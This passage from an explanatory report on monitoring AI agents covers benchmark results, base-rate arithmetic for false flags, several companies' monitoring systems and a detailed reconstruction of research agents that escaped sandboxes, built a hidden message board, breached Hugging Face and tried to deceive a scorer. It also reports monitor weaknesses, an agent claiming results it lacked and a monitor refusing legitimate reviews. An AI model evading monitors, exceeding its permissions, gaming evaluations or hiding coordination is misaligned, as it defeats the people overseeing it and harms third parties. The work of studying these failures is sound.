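But in a decomposition attack the user is responsible, and the user in these runs has spent several messages assembling a harmful project. If the agent refuses, the same person can try again with different wording. Providers already act against chatbot users for what they request, and a provider looking for user-directed misuse would want to see these runs. The researchers concede that the request itself is grounds for suspicion. Calling the flags false positives makes sense when deciding whether to stop the agent, but much less sense when deciding whether to review the account. A monitor that recorded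 refusals as a separate outcome would let an operator handle those two decisions differently.

The labels add some uncertainty because the researchers built these runs before they relabelled the benchmark. The new labels put the first harmful step at a different point in 294 of the 548 runs, typically a few messages later. Another 42 runs had no harmful action under the new labels.

### What synthetic runs leave uncertain

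Gemma 4 generated these runs and was also one of the monitors. The researchers repeated the three main tests on other models and found a similar pattern. Of the three monitors tested, the action monitor had the highest in-window share on decomposition for all ten models, between 43 and 56% with favourably chosen thresholds. This makes it unlikely that Gemma 4 did well only by recognising its own writing, but it doesn't show that the monitors would do as well on logs from real tools and real users.

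The researchers also told Gemma 4 the harmful goal when it wrote the decomposition runs, so the runs could contain hints that a real agent would not leave. When they regenerated 50 runs without telling it the goal, the AUC for the first eight messages fell only from 0.885 to 0.881. This rules out the most obvious source of hints, but there may be others.

Claude Opus 5 chose the first harmful step in the decomposition attacks, and no person labelled the runs. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 40 of the same runs and picked the same message as Claude in 27. Most of their disagreements were about whether an action was harmful at all. Claude found no harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful decomposition runs, and the researchers left those runs out of the timing results.

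The 10% limit is also loose. At a 2% limit, the three main monitors on Gemma 4 had a usable threshold in only one of six tests, each of which paired one monitor with one kind of attack. An operator with many legitimate runs to protect might therefore need a second check to use these monitors at all.

None of these scores measures how well a monitor detects abuse by someone trying to evade it, and detection can be much lower then.

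### Finding the step that went wrong

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can review runs in which nobody intends harm, whereas both attacks in the Oxford benchmark start with someone who does. Its 596 runs average 24 steps, and in 430 of them the agent goes wrong without an attacker. In one, the agent has to look up the addresses of three hotels in Miami. The lookup for the third fails, but the agent reports that it found all three addresses and supplies one it did not have.

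The benchmark sorts such failures into five kinds:

- going beyond what the user authorised
- relying on tools or permissions the agent lacks
- making claims without evidence
- skipping a required check
- losing track of what has already happened

The first kind is overreach as defined earlier, and skipping a required confirmation is often overreach too. Some of the others are ordinary mistakes with serious consequences, so the scores cover more than abuse.

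Wang and colleagues asked models whether each run was unsafe, which step was at fault and what kind of failure it was. They scored the answers with F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest detection score, and for trained human reviewers on the 536 synthetic runs:

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Is the run unsafe? | 80.3 | 91.0 |
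| Which step went wrong? | 59.4 | 89.6 |
| Which step, and which of five kinds of failure? | 45.9 | 81.6 |
| Which step, and which of twelve narrower kinds? | 36.1 | 73.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the last task, 37.9. The scoring was lenient, since an answer within three steps of the right one counted as correct. A flag from such a model would often be justified, but a reviewer would still have to search the log for the reason.

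The human scores may be inflated. The reviewers had trained alongside the people who labelled the data, and the benchmark kept only runs that all three annotators accepted, which removed the most debatable cases. Newer models may also have narrowed the gap.

The researchers also cut off each risky run just after the first risky action, to approximate what a live monitor would see. Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection score fell from 80 to 64. Its published scores imply that it caught about 88% of the unsafe complete runs and wrongly flagged about 24% of the safe ones, while on the shortened runs it caught about 40% and wrongly flagged about 7%. The score fell because the model tended to call unfinished runs safe. The models answered only yes or no, so nobody could lower a threshold to catch more unsafe runs.

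This is the opposite of the Oxford result, where monitors flagged too soon, probably because a user with a harmful project leaves suspicious preparation in the log, while an agent that oversteps on an ordinary task may give no sign beforehand. Monitors tuned on deliberate attacks could therefore miss overreach until it has had consequences. This explanation remains a hypothesis because the two benchmarks also used different models, instructions and scoring.

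### Guard models on agent logs

Guard models did worse than good general-purpose models in *HINTBench*. The best guard, ShieldAgent, scored 53.2 on detecting unsafe runs, and the two versions of AgentDoG scored 51.5 and 48.3. Calling every run unsafe would score about 43. Wang and colleagues used each guard with its original instructions, so the scores do not measure how well a guard could do after training on this kind of failure.

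General-purpose models also beat specialised guards on TraceSafe-Bench, a 2026 benchmark of multi-step tool use, according to Pramod and colleagues. Larger models were not always more accurate. Yen-Shan Chen and colleagues, who created the benchmark, attribute a guard's performance mostly to how well it reads the structured text of tool calls.

The Oxford results point to a different cause. Llama Guard 4 had an AUC of 0.91 on decomposition attacks and 0.80 on hijacking, where it caught 49% of the abusive runs. Presenting each message separately, so that tool results were easier to tell apart, changed the AUC by less than 0.02. Replacing the guard's list of forbidden content with one written for the benchmark made no difference on hijacking. Pramod and colleagues conclude that the problem was the guards' categories, since none of them describes an agent that follows an instruction its user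 never gave. TraceSafe-Bench covers other tasks, so reading ability may still matter more there. It does not measure when a flag occurs.

### Longer logs

The Oxford runs are short, averaging about 30 messages in the main decomposition set, and a monitor that works on a short log may not work on a long one. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tests this with an agent that reads a user's emails and pays her friends what she owes them.

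The researchers lengthened the logs, some to more than 50,000 tokens, by adding irrelevant emails and file searches. They planted one of four kinds of violation near the beginning, middle or end of each abusive log. In one kind, the agent pays an address that differs by a single letter from the right one, and in another it spends from a budget that the user had ruled out. Each abusive log had a counterpart without the violation, and monitors scored both from 1 to 5.

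The measure of success was the average score for abusive logs minus the average for legitimate ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, this gap narrowed as the logs grew and was close to zero beyond 50,000 tokens. In some tests on logs of more than 30,000 tokens, the legitimate versions scored higher than the abusive ones. Raising the threshold for flagging a log would not help in those tests, because the abusive logs would fall below it first.

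To fix this, the researchers split the work between two model calls. The first lists the relevant facts, such as who should be paid and who was paid, and the second judges only that list. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this restored a gap of more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation.

However, the test setup favoured the new method. Yang and colleagues gave the ordinary monitor general instructions and told it that actions without explicit authorisation are not suspicious, even though several of the planted violations were such actions. They gave the two-stage monitor separate instructions for each kind of violation, specifying what the first call should extract. In live use, nobody would know in advance which violation to look for. The study still gives good reason to test a monitor on logs as long as those it will have to read. It is weaker evidence that length alone caused the failure,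 or that a list of facts would fix it on tasks other than bank transfers.

With Claude Haiku 4.5, the ordinary monitor refused to assess any log shorter than 40,000 tokens in which the agent had split a large forbidden payment into smaller ones, apparently because it treated the review as a request to help with money laundering. The neutral wording of the first call avoided these refusals, but it was sometimes so neutral that the second call did not flag the payments as a violation.

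### Can a monitor predict harm?

Even a flag on the first harmful step leaves little time to respond. A monitor that could predict harm before that step would leave more. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) claim to do this with a simple probability model. They ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks and collected 357 runs.

After each step, one monitoring system records the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its latest action can be undone. Twelve rules turn these into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. A run reaches the violated level when, for example, the agent has read sensitive data and then does something irreversible over the network, such as sending an email.

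The researchers then counted how often runs moved from one level to another in a single step. They treated the result as a Markov chain, a model in which the next level depends only on the current one. If P is the table of these probabilities, the chance of a violation within h steps from level i is

[Pʰ]ᵢ,violated

where Pʰ is the table multiplied by itself h times. A run at the mild level has a 13% chance of going straight to a violation, a 74% chance of staying mild and a 13% chance of becoming elevated. From the elevated level, the chance of a violation at the next step is 7%. The chance of a violation within two steps from mild is therefore

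0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) ≈ 0.24

and within five steps it is 46%. The monitor looks up this probability after each action, using a separate table for each category of task, and flags the run if it is too high.

In 72 test runs, this monitor flagged 94.7% of those that ended in a violation, on average 3.7 steps before the violation. It also flagged 11.8% of the other runs. Claude Haiku, judging each step separately, caught 52.6% of the runs with violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the others. When it could also read the three most recent actions, it caught slightly more but wrongly flagged 47.1%.

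Most of the monitor's success in those results could come from knowing the category of the task. Violations occurred in all 100 runs about research and communication and in 80 of the 100 about data handling, but in only 6 of the 157 about system administration and debugging. Someone who flagged every run in the first two categories without reading any of them would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). That is almost the same as the monitor's performance, and the warning would come at the start of the run.

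A better test is whether the monitor can distinguish runs that will go wrong from safe runs in the same category. In data handling, the only category with many of both, the predicted chance of a violation within five steps was 56 to 67% at every risk level short of a violation, so the risk level added little information.

The labels also favoured the probability model, because the rules that define its risk levels helped determine what counted as a violation. Those rules are based on which tool the agent used, not on what it sent. If an agent read customer records and emailed a properly anonymised summary, as its user had asked, the email could still be labelled a violation, and a judge that classified it as harmless would be marked wrong. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the number of violations.

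They also report that every agent will commit a violation if it runs long enough. This follows from how they built the model, in which a violation is the only level a run can never leave. The model has no level for finishing the task, although 171 of the real runs ended safely.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict how a sequence of actions will end when it sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one. It contains 1,000 written sequences in five fields, including academia, cybersecurity and politics. GPT-5-mini wrote them in pairs that share a task, one honest and one with a hidden aim, which makes it harder for a monitor to succeed by recognising the type of task. In one example, the steps in an admissions process include publishing the criteria, adjusting the weights in the scoring guide and discussing how well applicants fit with faculty members. These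 steps are normal, but in the dishonest version they prepare for choosing candidates with ties to particular professors.

Human judges had an average F1 of 0.91 on a scale of 0 to 1. Always answering "unethical" would score 0.67, because half the sequences are unethical, and the smallest Qwen3 model scored exactly 0.67 in every field. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, reached 0.84. The Qwen3Guard models scored between 0.18 and 0.26 because they were trained on openly harmful material and flagged few of the sequences. Having a model reason before it answered often lowered its score, and the average for the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 fell by 0.21.

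Some prediction therefore seems possible from the steps alone, but the human score is less reliable than it looks. Each judge saw only a sample of the sequences, the researchers excluded judges who did very badly, and the rest agreed with one another only moderately. GPT-5-mini may also have left clues in the dishonest versions. The researchers removed giveaway phrases such as "frame as", but they cannot have found every difference.

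An accurate prediction would still justify only a milder response than a flag on a harmful act. In the admissions example, nobody has yet done anything forbidden, and an honest committee could have taken the same steps. Asking a person to approve the next important action would be proportionate, but shutting the agent down would not, because the abuse might never happen. For the benchmark's main score, the monitor sees every step up to the unethical one, so a correct prediction may come only one step before the act, leaving little time to respond.

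## Why does most flagged activity turn out to be legitimate?

Abuse is rare, so a monitor that wrongly flags even a small share of ordinary runs can produce more false flags than true ones. Many of the false flags are for work that closely resembles abuse, and the log often doesn't show whether anyone had authorised it.

### The arithmetic of rare abuse

Suppose an operator's agents complete 100,000 runs, of which 100 are abusive, and a monitor flags 95% of the abusive ones. The table compares two false-positive rates, assuming a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flag. All the inputs are invented.

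| | 10% false-positive rate | 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive runs flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Legitimate runs flagged | 9,990 | 100 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 49% |
| Time to check every flag | 1,681 hours | 32 hours |

At eight hours a day, one reviewer would need about 210 working days to clear the first queue and about four to clear the second. Only one in 106 flags in the first queue identifies an abusive run.

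The general formula is

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of runs that are abusive, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate. Better recall hardly helps when F is high. At a 10% false-positive rate, a monitor that caught all 100 abusive runs would still have a precision of only 1%. The rarity of abuse matters much more. If only 10 of the 100,000 runs were abusive, precision at the 0.1% rate would fall from 49% to about 9%. Overlooking this is known as the base-rate fallacy, and *PreAct-Bench* uses the same formula to correct for it. The 10% limit that Pramod and colleagues set is useful for comparing monitors, but an operator who adopted it would face something like the first queue.

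Published tests tend to understate the share of alerts that are false because their data contain so much abuse. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the test samples. One detector they trained themselves had a respectable-looking AUC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, with about 12 false alerts for every true one. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a similar effect for a detector of failed runs. Its precision was 97 to 99% on test data in which 87% of runs had failed, but it would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did.

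Precision also depends on the kind of legitimate runs being monitored. Abbasi and colleagues trained a detector that flagged 12% of ordinary legitimate runs and 39% of harder ones. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's goal. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of legitimate runs in one benchmark and 31% in another, which included hard cases. If 2% of runs were hijacked, its precision would be 32% on the first benchmark and 5% on the second. An operator whose agents do security testing all day would probably see results closer to the second.

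A long queue can also make reviewers less careful. Hyrax reports on a test by Anthropic in which people approved or blocked an agent's commands. They blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These people were reviewing commands one by one as the agent worked, so security staff who read whole logs may do better.

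### Snowflake's review of 610 flagged sessions

In October 2026, the cloud data company Snowflake published a rare breakdown of flagged activity from real work. Its reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions from the company's internal data and judged 561 to be authorised engineering and security work. They confirmed 21 as detections and classed 2 as candidate detections. The other 26 needed more context.

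The detector first puts log events into a common format, replaces identities with aliases and removes sensitive data. It splits long sessions into overlapping chunks, and a triage step sends selected items to a separate stage for judgement. The detector then combines the chunk results into one finding for the session, with references to the original events. If a model returns an error or an unreadable answer, the system records a failure, so a software fault can't be mistaken for a harmless session. Reviewers then read the original request, the agent's actions, any evidence of authorisation and the outcome.

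Most of the flagged work was defensive security review, troubleshooting, permission checks, code optimisation or analysis of telemetry (the data that systems record about their own operation). Such work can look suspicious. An agent investigating a failed login, for example, may list accounts, open configuration files and test which credentials still work, much as an intruder would. Snowflake found that neither the technique nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for context. The confirmed cases included user-directed misuse and agents that went beyond the apparent scope of a request. Some of these actions were blocked, while others took effect.

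The 21 confirmed cases are 3.4% of the flags. If all the candidates and unresolved cases also proved to be abuse, the share would rise to 8%. Either way, reviewers read at least a dozen sessions for each real case. But these are Snowflake's own figures for a product it is preparing to release, and the company says they don't represent accuracy in live service. They also don't measure how many cases the detector missed, because the reviewers only looked at sessions it had flagged.

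The same post mentions 98.2% accuracy for fast decision models, but accuracy is a poor measure of a monitor's usefulness when abuse is rare. If accuracy means the share of all runs that a monitor classifies correctly, a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate in the invented example.

The two versions of Snowflake's post describe the detector's scope differently. In the version with the 610 sessions, the detector focuses on cyber misuse attributable to a user and isn't designed to find misalignment in general, even though some of the confirmed cases involved agents overstepping. In the other version, it covers both overreach and user-directed misuse, across cyber threats, biological threats and breaches of company policy. It is therefore unclear how far the 3.4% applies to the broader detector.

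The second version reports two other trials. In one, the detector read about 12,000 runs by engineering staff and flagged three people. One case was a real problem, in which an agent had terminated a process for every user of a cloud workspace. The other two were software development that resembled network enumeration (listing the machines and services on a network). Three language models also reviewed every run, and people settled the models' disagreements. This review could have revealed cases the detector missed, but Snowflake doesn't say how many it found.

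Snowflake now applies the detector to about 18,000 internal runs a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36. The false-positive rate on this traffic must therefore be below roughly 0.2%, which is far below the limit in the Oxford benchmark. Nobody outside the company knows how much abuse the detector still catches at that setting.

### The same commands in defence and attack

The other trial covered about 6,000 sessions by Snowflake staff who test the company's defences by attacking them. The detector initially found risky activity by every participant, but it issued no alerts for the same commands once it took into account what the testers had permission to do. The result doesn't show whether the detector would have noticed a tester who went beyond the agreed scope.

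Security work often produces this ambiguity. A scan for open ports, through which a computer accepts connections, helps an owner find weaknesses to fix and an intruder find a way in. A script that searches a company's code for exposed passwords is also useful to both.

The action log usually contains only one of the three permissions in the earlier definition, the user's, in the form of a request. The operator's rules may be in the agent's standing instructions, or in a staff handbook that the agent never reads. The system owner's consent may be in a contract, a support ticket or someone's memory of a meeting. Even a complete record of the agent's actions may therefore not show a monitor whether they were permitted.

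Asking users to state their authorisation in the conversation doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can lie. The GTG-1002 attackers, for example, claimed to be doing defensive testing. A monitor that accepts such claims will miss these attackers, but it will flag honest testers if it ignores the claims.

### Permission that nobody wrote down

Sometimes the authorisation isn't recorded anywhere because nobody decided what the agent could do. Chetan Arora, who says a monitor is only as good as its boundary, told The Indian Express that without explicit limits, monitors end up checking against a vague, unwritten sense of good behaviour. An agent can also gradually gain access to more tools without anyone reconsidering whether it still needs them all.

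Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, describe how an agent's authority often remains implicit after a team has chosen to build it, scattered among prompts, tool descriptions and the scripts that run it. Setting a retry limit is also a decision about the agent's authority, and leaving the limit out is a common cause of runaway behaviour. If an agent is refused access and tries again four times, a monitor can count the attempts, but without a limit, a reviewer has to guess whether four was too many.

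Unclear permission leads to missed abuse as well as false flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the classifier had let through and found that, in most cases, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed. For example, a user might tell the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes). That request doesn't mention force-pushing, which can overwrite the project's history, but the classifier could treat it as consent. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

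### Writing the scope down

Arora and colleagues propose that teams write a delegation policy before they deploy an agent. It defines the task, the conditions for stopping and what the agent may remember, and it sorts actions into three tiers. In their example, an agent helps a hospital prepare patients for discharge:

| Tier | Rule | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The agent may act alone | Read the patient's chart and compare medication lists |
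| Advisory | A person must approve first | Draft discharge instructions for a clinician |
| Prohibited | The agent may never do it | Sign a discharge order or change a standing medication order |

With this policy, a monitor can flag a signed discharge order without inferring what the hospital wanted, and ignore the thousands of times the agent opens a chart. The policy also requires the agent to stop if chart data is still missing after two hours, so a reviewer can tell persistence from overreach.

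But someone has to write the policy and keep it accurate. Arora and colleagues want teams to repeat their tests whenever the underlying model changes, and they suggest a lighter policy for low-risk agents. They developed the proposal with two experienced practitioners and haven't yet tested it on real systems, so we don't know how many false flags it would prevent. A policy also can't anticipate every action, particularly when people use an agent because the steps of a task are hard to predict. If the policy is too narrow, the monitor will flag useful work that nobody thought to list.

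Software can enforce part of a written scope. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents* describes an upper limit on an agent's privileges that cannot be changed from within the agent's session. This blocks some forbidden actions, so a monitor has fewer to judge. But a user who needs a different scope has to close the session and open another. The limit also controls only what the agent can access, not why, so an agent with permission to read customer records for a billing report could read the same records for a fraudster.

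### Recording who authorised what

An authorisation record would let a monitor check a claim of permission against something other than the conversation. The record must identify who gave permission, for which task and system, and when the permission expires. Snowflake's *Agent identity* describes one building block, a login token that an agent receives for a single task on a user's behalf. Snowflake then marks the session as an agent's in its audit records, which helps a reviewer distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. However, it doesn't mark agent sessions that use only certain other kinds of token.

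Broad records are easier to maintain but more dangerous. If an operator exempts its whole security team from alerts, the monitor will stop raising most false flags on that team, but it will also fail to flag a member who steals data. A record limited to one target for one week avoids this, but someone has to renew it whenever the work overruns, or the monitor will flag legitimate testing.

A model provider usually has no access to such records, so OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* asks the customer's user or operator to compare the agent's actions with the work they intended. OpenAI's alert may not include a reason, for example if the customer has arranged for OpenAI to retain none of its data. The customer then has to find the affected run in its own records, which will be hard if it keeps few.

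### A second review stage

Another remedy is a two-stage monitor, in which the second stage discards false flags before a person sees them. In Claude Code's auto mode, the first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, the second stage considers the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far:

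| | Legitimate actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

If these rates held for 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, the second stage would cut false alarms from about 8,490 to 400 and raise precision from 1% to 17%. It would also let through about ten more dangerous actions. The miss rate, also 17%, is estimated from only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30%. The trade is reasonable for someone who would otherwise let the agent act without checks, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may be a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action.

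Monitoring at larger scales needs extra stages of review. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a first pass over Anthropic's transcripts selected 9.2 million, or 1.9%, for closer review, and the company used its own models to work out what had happened. The search found four models that had reached the open internet. One incident may span many transcripts, so we can't calculate precision from these numbers, but no team of people could have read 9.2 million transcripts. For Anthropic's routine monitoring, a second stage leaves about 50 runs a week for researchers to read, as ai.rud.is (2026) notes in a commentary on the company's August risk report. Researchers can manage that number, but if the second stage wrongly discards a run, they won't see it in that queue.

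A second stage helps most if it has information the first lacked. Snowflake's second stage also receives context such as the person's role and the scope of their authorisation. Anthropic's second stage receives the same material as the first and only analyses it for longer, so it can't detect a permission that was never in the conversation.

### Thresholds by severity

Low precision doesn't always make a flag a waste of time. Reviewing a flag is worthwhile if

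precision × harm prevented > cost of review

If a review costs $20 and only 1% of flags are correct, an operator spends an average of $2,000 on reviews for each abusive run it catches. Reviewing is worth the money if catching an abusive run prevents more than that in harm on average. An operator can therefore accept many false flags for actions that could destroy a production database, but far fewer for actions that could at worst overwrite a scratch file.

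To do this, the operator needs to measure severity separately from suspicion. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a scale from 0 to 10 that the company used to grade flagged sessions. A fully reversible action in the user's own workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. An operator could have a person review every flag that scores 7 or above and only a random sample of the rest.

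OpenAI sorts alerts from its internal coding agents by severity. Over five months its monitor covered tens of millions of runs, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. That averages about seven a day, and many came from OpenAI staff testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is some evidence about how often the monitor misses cases, which Snowflake's review couldn't provide because it covered only flagged sessions. The evidence is limited, since employees can only report what they notice.

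Grading by severity has two drawbacks. The grade depends on facts that may be missing from the log, such as whether a database holds test data or real customers' records. A high threshold also means reviewers don't see minor abuse, which can add up. A single unwanted edit to a public wiki would score close to 0, but DseWiki's moderator had to clean up thousands of them.

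## Why did monitoring not stop the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026?

Agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability breached Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, 2026. OpenAI linked the breach to its agents on July 20, almost eight weeks after staff first noticed agents misbehaving. As far as OpenAI's account shows, no monitor of the kind described in the earlier sections was reading these agents' logs. The warnings came from an internal team and from tools that watch networks and servers, and nobody connected them in time.

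OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They reconstructed what the agents did from their logs. The scope they agreed with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its own investigation, so what is known about the missed warnings comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

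### The test and the shared server

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use it to obtain a secret string, called the flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it applies to customers' agents to measure the models' full ability.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access, but it could install software from Artifactory, a package server inside OpenAI's research network. Until early July, many agents used the same login for this server, so one agent could leave a file there for others to find. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

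### Three warnings before the breach

The first message board began on May 12, when an agent in a training run could not reach a protein database it needed and left a note on the package server asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. On May 26, agents used the server to reach the internet. That same day, agents in a separate training run, which had some internet access, found six exposed Hugging Face login tokens and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July breach.

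Around the same date in late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't name the team or say what it did next. It says that new forms of agent behaviour don't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that it has since had to clarify who must respond. The most likely explanation is therefore that the team had no clear duty to report what it saw, or no obvious person to report it to.

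On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a scan for open ports across many machines. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. On-call staff still advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so a port sweep may have looked like part of the job. But the agents had permission to attack only their assigned targets, which did not include OpenAI's research network. The responders also seem to have missed the most serious fact, that agents had gained administrator rights over the package server the day before. OpenAI describes its staff finding this only in July.

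Heavy traffic from the agents brought the package server down late on July 4, and an alert followed on July 5. This time responders found an unauthorised user account and add-on programs that let agents run commands on the server. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the route to administrator access. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops the server software. Evaluations resumed on July 7.

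OpenAI treated the problem as a compromised server and repaired the server reasonably well. But the people leading the incident response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although responders had found it eight days earlier.

Rebuilding the server also did not change the agents' behaviour. It erased the old messages, but the research model had done some of its training while agents had the board and unauthorised internet access. OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply as training went on. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt server, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

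### From the breach to the discovery

OpenAI describes no alert between July 5 and July 19. On July 9, agents broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it to reach the internet more freely. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face login tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, agents used another technique to make a Hugging Face server disclose confidential data, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. They went from controlling one part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

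OpenAI's monitoring did not end the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them but do not know what it was. Hugging Face, which had found the intrusion through its own investigation, locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to find out whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI does not say that it checked at that stage whether its own agents were the attacker. It had more reason to check than most companies would, because less than two weeks earlier it had found its agents in control of one of its own servers.

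The first alert that worked came at 12:03 UTC on July 19 and flagged unusual requests by accounts associated with the package server. It occurred only because agents had begun attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI says was not part of the Hugging Face breach.

Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage and took full control of a machine outside their sandbox. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and had come across the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

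### What the logs show one at a time

According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and 13. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

A monitor that scored each run separately would have scored the attack in hundreds of pieces, some of which looked fairly harmless. On July 11, for example, one agent read four files in a public Hugging Face dataset, where other agents had put data taken from Hugging Face's servers. The agent that read the files never accessed those servers itself, so its tool calls showed little more than a download from a public page.

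A single log can also mislead a reviewer about the cause of an agent's behavior. Many agents worked on assignments from other agents. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. In any one of those nine logs, the assignment would look like text that an outsider had put into a tool result, as in a hijacking. A reviewer who compared the logs could see that the messages came from OpenAI's own agents and that others had willingly joined them, so the behavior was overreach rather than hijacking.

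Stopping a single agent would not have stopped the project either. The agent that started the main board handed its notes to another agent with a larger budget, and material that agents left on the server remained after their runs ended. On July 19, agents running on a different model found some of this material and used it to regain administrator access.

The scale of the activity would have been easier to notice on the server than in the logs. A single note from an agent asking for help is minor, but within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. A baseline monitor that counted new entries on the package server would probably have flagged this without reading any of them.

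Monitoring each run separately could still have worked. Many logs were incriminating on their own, because agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." If a monitor had flagged that run, a reviewer would have found the message board and, through it, the other agents. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it used them mainly on its internal coding agents, not on research runs like these.

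The agents did not alert people to the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues searched the logs and found between three and six agents that considered telling a person about the hacking or cheating, but none did. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead. In one case, an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and another agent said no because this would be social engineering, meaning the manipulation of a person to gain access. Agents could object to each other's plans, but their objections rarely changed what happened.

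### Why unsolvable tasks mattered

No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks in OpenAI's tests. These were 22% of the tasks, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An agent that cannot finish its task in the intended way has a reason to look for other ways. In ExploitGym, it might look for a different version of the program it has to attack, which leads it to the package server, where it can find the board. It also has more time to find the board, because it keeps working when other agents would have finished. OpenAI found that agents that could do more reasoning were more likely to join the board. The factor of 47 may therefore reflect longer runs as well as impossible tasks, and OpenAI's figures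 don't separate the two.

A task that no model has solved may still be solvable. But ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness, which is more than OpenAI's 22%. Both figures could be right if agents sometimes got the flag another way.

The agents attacked Hugging Face because of a misunderstanding. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed an automated scorer would read their logs and reject flags obtained this way. They hoped data on Hugging Face would help them deceive the scorer. OpenAI was not actually using such a scorer, so an agent could have submitted the calculated flag and passed.

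OpenAI's report puts more weight on agents trying to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues used software to classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The researchers did not check these classifications closely, and they note that the two motives were hard to tell apart.

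Operators can often identify unsolvable tasks before a run starts and plan monitoring around them. ExploitGym's creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and the training tasks that led to the first notes in May also depended on files the agents could not reach. OpenAI could have removed such tasks, shortened their time limits, or watched those runs more closely.

### Would OpenAI's new monitor have caught it?

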